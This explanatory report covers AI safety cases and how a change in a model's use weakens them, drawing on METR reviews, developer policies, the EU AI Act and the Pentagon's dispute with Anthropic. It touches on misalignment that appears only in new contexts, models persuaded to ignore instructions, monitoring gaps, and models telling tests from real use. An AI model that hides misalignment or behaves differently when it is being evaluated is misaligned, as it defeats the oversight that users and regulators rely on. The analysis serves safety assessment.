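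Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach that is good for finding gaps but does not give a balanced estimate of the risk. They were also unsure whether Google had used the argument to make a decision or published it as research. Their review took six people one day a week for three months. Google DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for successor models within four months, so a similar review begun on the day of publication would have left about a month to use the findings.

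### When capability is the main safeguard

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also begins with an inability argument, claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed). Later claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent the harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic concluded, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher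 risk.

Their review was fairly light, since they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The effect of a change in use depends on why the risk was low. A model's capability limits still apply in a new use, but monitoring covers only the settings where it was installed. Much of the monitoring in Anthropic's report covers how the company's own staff use its models. A bank that connects Claude to its payment system gets the same capability limits but has to build much of the monitoring itself.

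Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find than expected. A model with this kind of misalignment could behave well throughout its old use and badly in a new one, and records from the old use would contain no sign of the problem.

Limited capability is also a safeguard, but developers are working to make models more capable. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026, and could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of how earlier models had performed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that AI agents can now recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that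 would take people weeks.

An inability argument depends on tests that the model fails. Even if Mythos 5 had failed all 38 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could have been as high as 8%, by the rule of thumb. Once a model starts passing the tests, the developer has to write harder ones or find another argument.

METR's conclusions about a second danger, that models could automate AI research, show how little margin remains. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the overall risk from misaligned models "very low". When Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about automated research in February 2026, METR found that the company had not adequately supported it (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). By November, METR still judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to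 be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### A separate case for each deployment

Srivastava would assess a configured system instead of a model. The refund agent's safety depends on its tools, its spending limit and the staff who watch it, as well as on the model. This approach is closest to how safety cases work elsewhere. The experiments on agents also support it, because the same model could be safe in one piece of software and unsafe in another. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that developers may need narrower cases for specific applications as models become more capable.

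This approach handles a planned change of use well. If the shop decides to sell medicines, it can write a claim about overdoses and test it before the first sale. The approach also gives the work to people who know the job. The shop's pharmacist is much more likely than the model's developer to know which questions customers ask.

The number of deployments makes it hard to review each one thoroughly. The review of Google DeepMind's argument took a total of about four months of full-time work, so reviewing 1,000 deployments as thoroughly would take over 330 years of work. Most deployments don't need that much review. For example, a tool that suggests subject lines for emails can hurt almost nobody. But somebody has to decide which deployments do need it, and decide again when a deployment changes, such as when the email tool starts sending the emails itself.

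The customer also lacks much of the evidence. The shop can test how the agent behaves, but it can't inspect the training data or see the developer's private tests. Germany had a similar problem with Euro Hawk. The developer could supply a module for the customer's safety case, listing what the model can and can't do and under what conditions. No such module would cover a general assistant, because its users can change the job from one sentence to the next.

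### Limits on use

A developer can also narrow the mission by forbidding some uses, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways and as AI companies do through usage policies. If a limit works, the safety case has to cover only the remaining uses.

Whether it works depends on how the developer enforces it. A clause in a contract relies on the customer's honesty. Software that scans conversations can catch some violations, but only if the conversations pass through the developer's servers. Srivastava sets a stricter standard, requiring something outside the model to enforce each limit on what an agent may do, because a model can be persuaded to ignore its instructions. In the refund example, a separate server rejects any payment above the limit.

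A filter can enforce a refund limit because a computer can compare two amounts. Filters work less well for restricting the purposes a model is used for. A rule against medical diagnosis leaves it unclear whether the model may say if a rash could be measles, and a request for the layout of a power station could come from an electrician or a saboteur. Even a perfect filter can't restrain someone who has downloaded the model and runs it on their own computers.

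Limits are therefore most useful when a new use requires a new permission, such as access to bank accounts or weapons. They help much less when the new use looks the same from outside as the old one, as when a company starts using a writing assistant to draft instructions for nurses.

### What makes developers reassess a model

The largest developers have published policies that commit them to assessing dangerous capabilities. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and does an additional assessment when it releases a much more capable model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys existing ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on regular tests with alert thresholds set below the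 dangerous level.

| What changes | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model becomes more capable | New assessment | New assessment | Regular tests, with a fuller assessment after an alert |
| People get a new form of access | Mainly through the next regular report | New assessment if the old one no longer reasonably applies, for instance after releasing the model for download | Assessment before external release |
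| People find a new use for the same model | Mainly through the next regular report | Only if it comes with a significant change in deployment, such as a major new feature | If monitoring after release suggests a need |

Increased capability is the strongest trigger in all three policies, and it can take effect before anyone outside the company uses the model. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity.

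A new use is the weakest trigger for updating a safety case. Google DeepMind's policy allows for an update when monitoring after release makes it necessary, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the policy gives little detail about what would count as necessary. The advantage of Anthropic's regular schedule is that the next report is due even if nobody has noticed a change, but a new use could spread for months before then.

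These choices make sense for the risks that the policies address. The risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon depends more on the model's capabilities than on the product it is used in. But an ambulance service might take a model it has used to write letters and start to use it to decide which emergency calls are urgent. The model is no more capable, and the service already had access to it. Probably none of the three policies would require a new assessment, even though a mistake could now kill a patient.

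### What EU law requires when the purpose changes

The EU's AI Act is designed to cover cases like the ambulance service. It defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. Some purposes are high-risk, including sorting emergency calls, screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market.

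If someone then makes a *substantial modification*, the system needs a new assessment. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A new purpose can therefore require a new assessment even if the software stays the same.

Under the Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The ambulance service could not rely on the developer's paperwork for a writing assistant. The original provider must help by supplying information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A usage policy that rules this out can therefore shift legal work to the customer without making the new use any safer.

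General-purpose models are subject to separate rules that depend more on computing power. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold is a poor guide to safety, because Qi and colleagues made Llama 2 less safe by fine-tuning it on about 50,000 ordinary examples, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train the model.

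The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models fills part of the gap. It lists a material change in how people use a model as one reason to update the model's risk report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, which commits them to more on changes of use than their own policies do.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the proposal, a new purpose could still create duties under these rules.

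### The Pentagon and Claude

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces and their suppliers must settle such questions by contract or in court. The most prominent dispute is over Claude, which Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon under a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. After talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of the company's products in Pentagon work.

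Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not oppose partly autonomous ones. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values.

In the weapons case, years of good results with analysts checking the model's targets would not establish that the model is reliable without the analysts, just as Tesla's supervised miles do not establish that its cars are reliable without a driver.

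The surveillance argument is about whether the purpose is acceptable, not whether the model is reliable. A more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective, and therefore worse from Anthropic's point of view, so testing could not settle the disagreement between the two sides.

Pentagon officials said they had no intention of using Claude for either purpose. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. They could argue that in a democracy those decisions belong to elected leaders, Congress and the courts. The Pentagon also has its own rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09.

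A practical argument also supports the Pentagon's side, because the control that lets a supplier enforce a usage limit can make the system less dependable for the customer. The supplier may be able to block or alter the system in the middle of an operation. Soldiers who depend on a model to track incoming missiles would also face a new hazard if it misread the situation and refused a request.

That is a reason to avoid Claude for some missions, but a weaker reason for the designation. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another company's model without restricting what its contractors used.

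The courts have reached different conclusions, partly because the government made two designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

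Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, so the rulings do not replace a safety case for that use. If the military wanted to use Claude this way, somebody would have to test how it performs without an analyst, in conditions close to combat. Anthropic knows the model in detail and the Pentagon knows the missions, so a good test would need help from both.

### How far the comparison with vehicles and drones goes

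A new job can undermine evidence about a language model in many of the same ways as it undermines evidence about a drone. "Internal deployment" had the same role in Google DeepMind's argument as "unpopulated farmland" had in the crop drone's, because everything below it in the argument depended on a setting that could change. Unwritten assumptions are equally hard to find for both kinds of system.

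The statistics transfer less well to general models because nobody can list every type of request people might make, whereas an engineer can draw up a reasonable list of scenario types for a delivery route. Untested kinds of request therefore limit what the model's record can show, as snow did for the vehicle that had driven only on dry roads. Developers can avoid this problem by restricting what the model is used for, as with the refund agent, or by limiting their claims to particular catastrophes.

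A general model also has no obvious safe state. Refusing is a safe response to a request to build a bomb, much as pulling over can be for a truck, but it could leave someone in a medical emergency without help. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records might have deleted the old copies before finishing the new ones. As with Kodiak's trucks, the right fallback depends on the task, and a general model may have thousands of tasks.

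Retesting, however, is far easier for a general AI model than for a physical system. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a drone, that could mean 3,000 flights. A developer running 100 copies of a model at once could complete 3,000 one-minute trials in half an hour and repeat them after every update. The trials still have to resemble the new mission, and the model may be able to distinguish them from real use.

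Developers can usually test the current version of a model at low cost, so they don't have the Navy's excuse for relying on an old prototype's record. But someone has to know that the model's use has changed before the right test can be written. Waymo knows where each of its cars is, while a developer whose model runs on a customer's own computers may not find out that it has started sorting emergency calls until something goes wrong.
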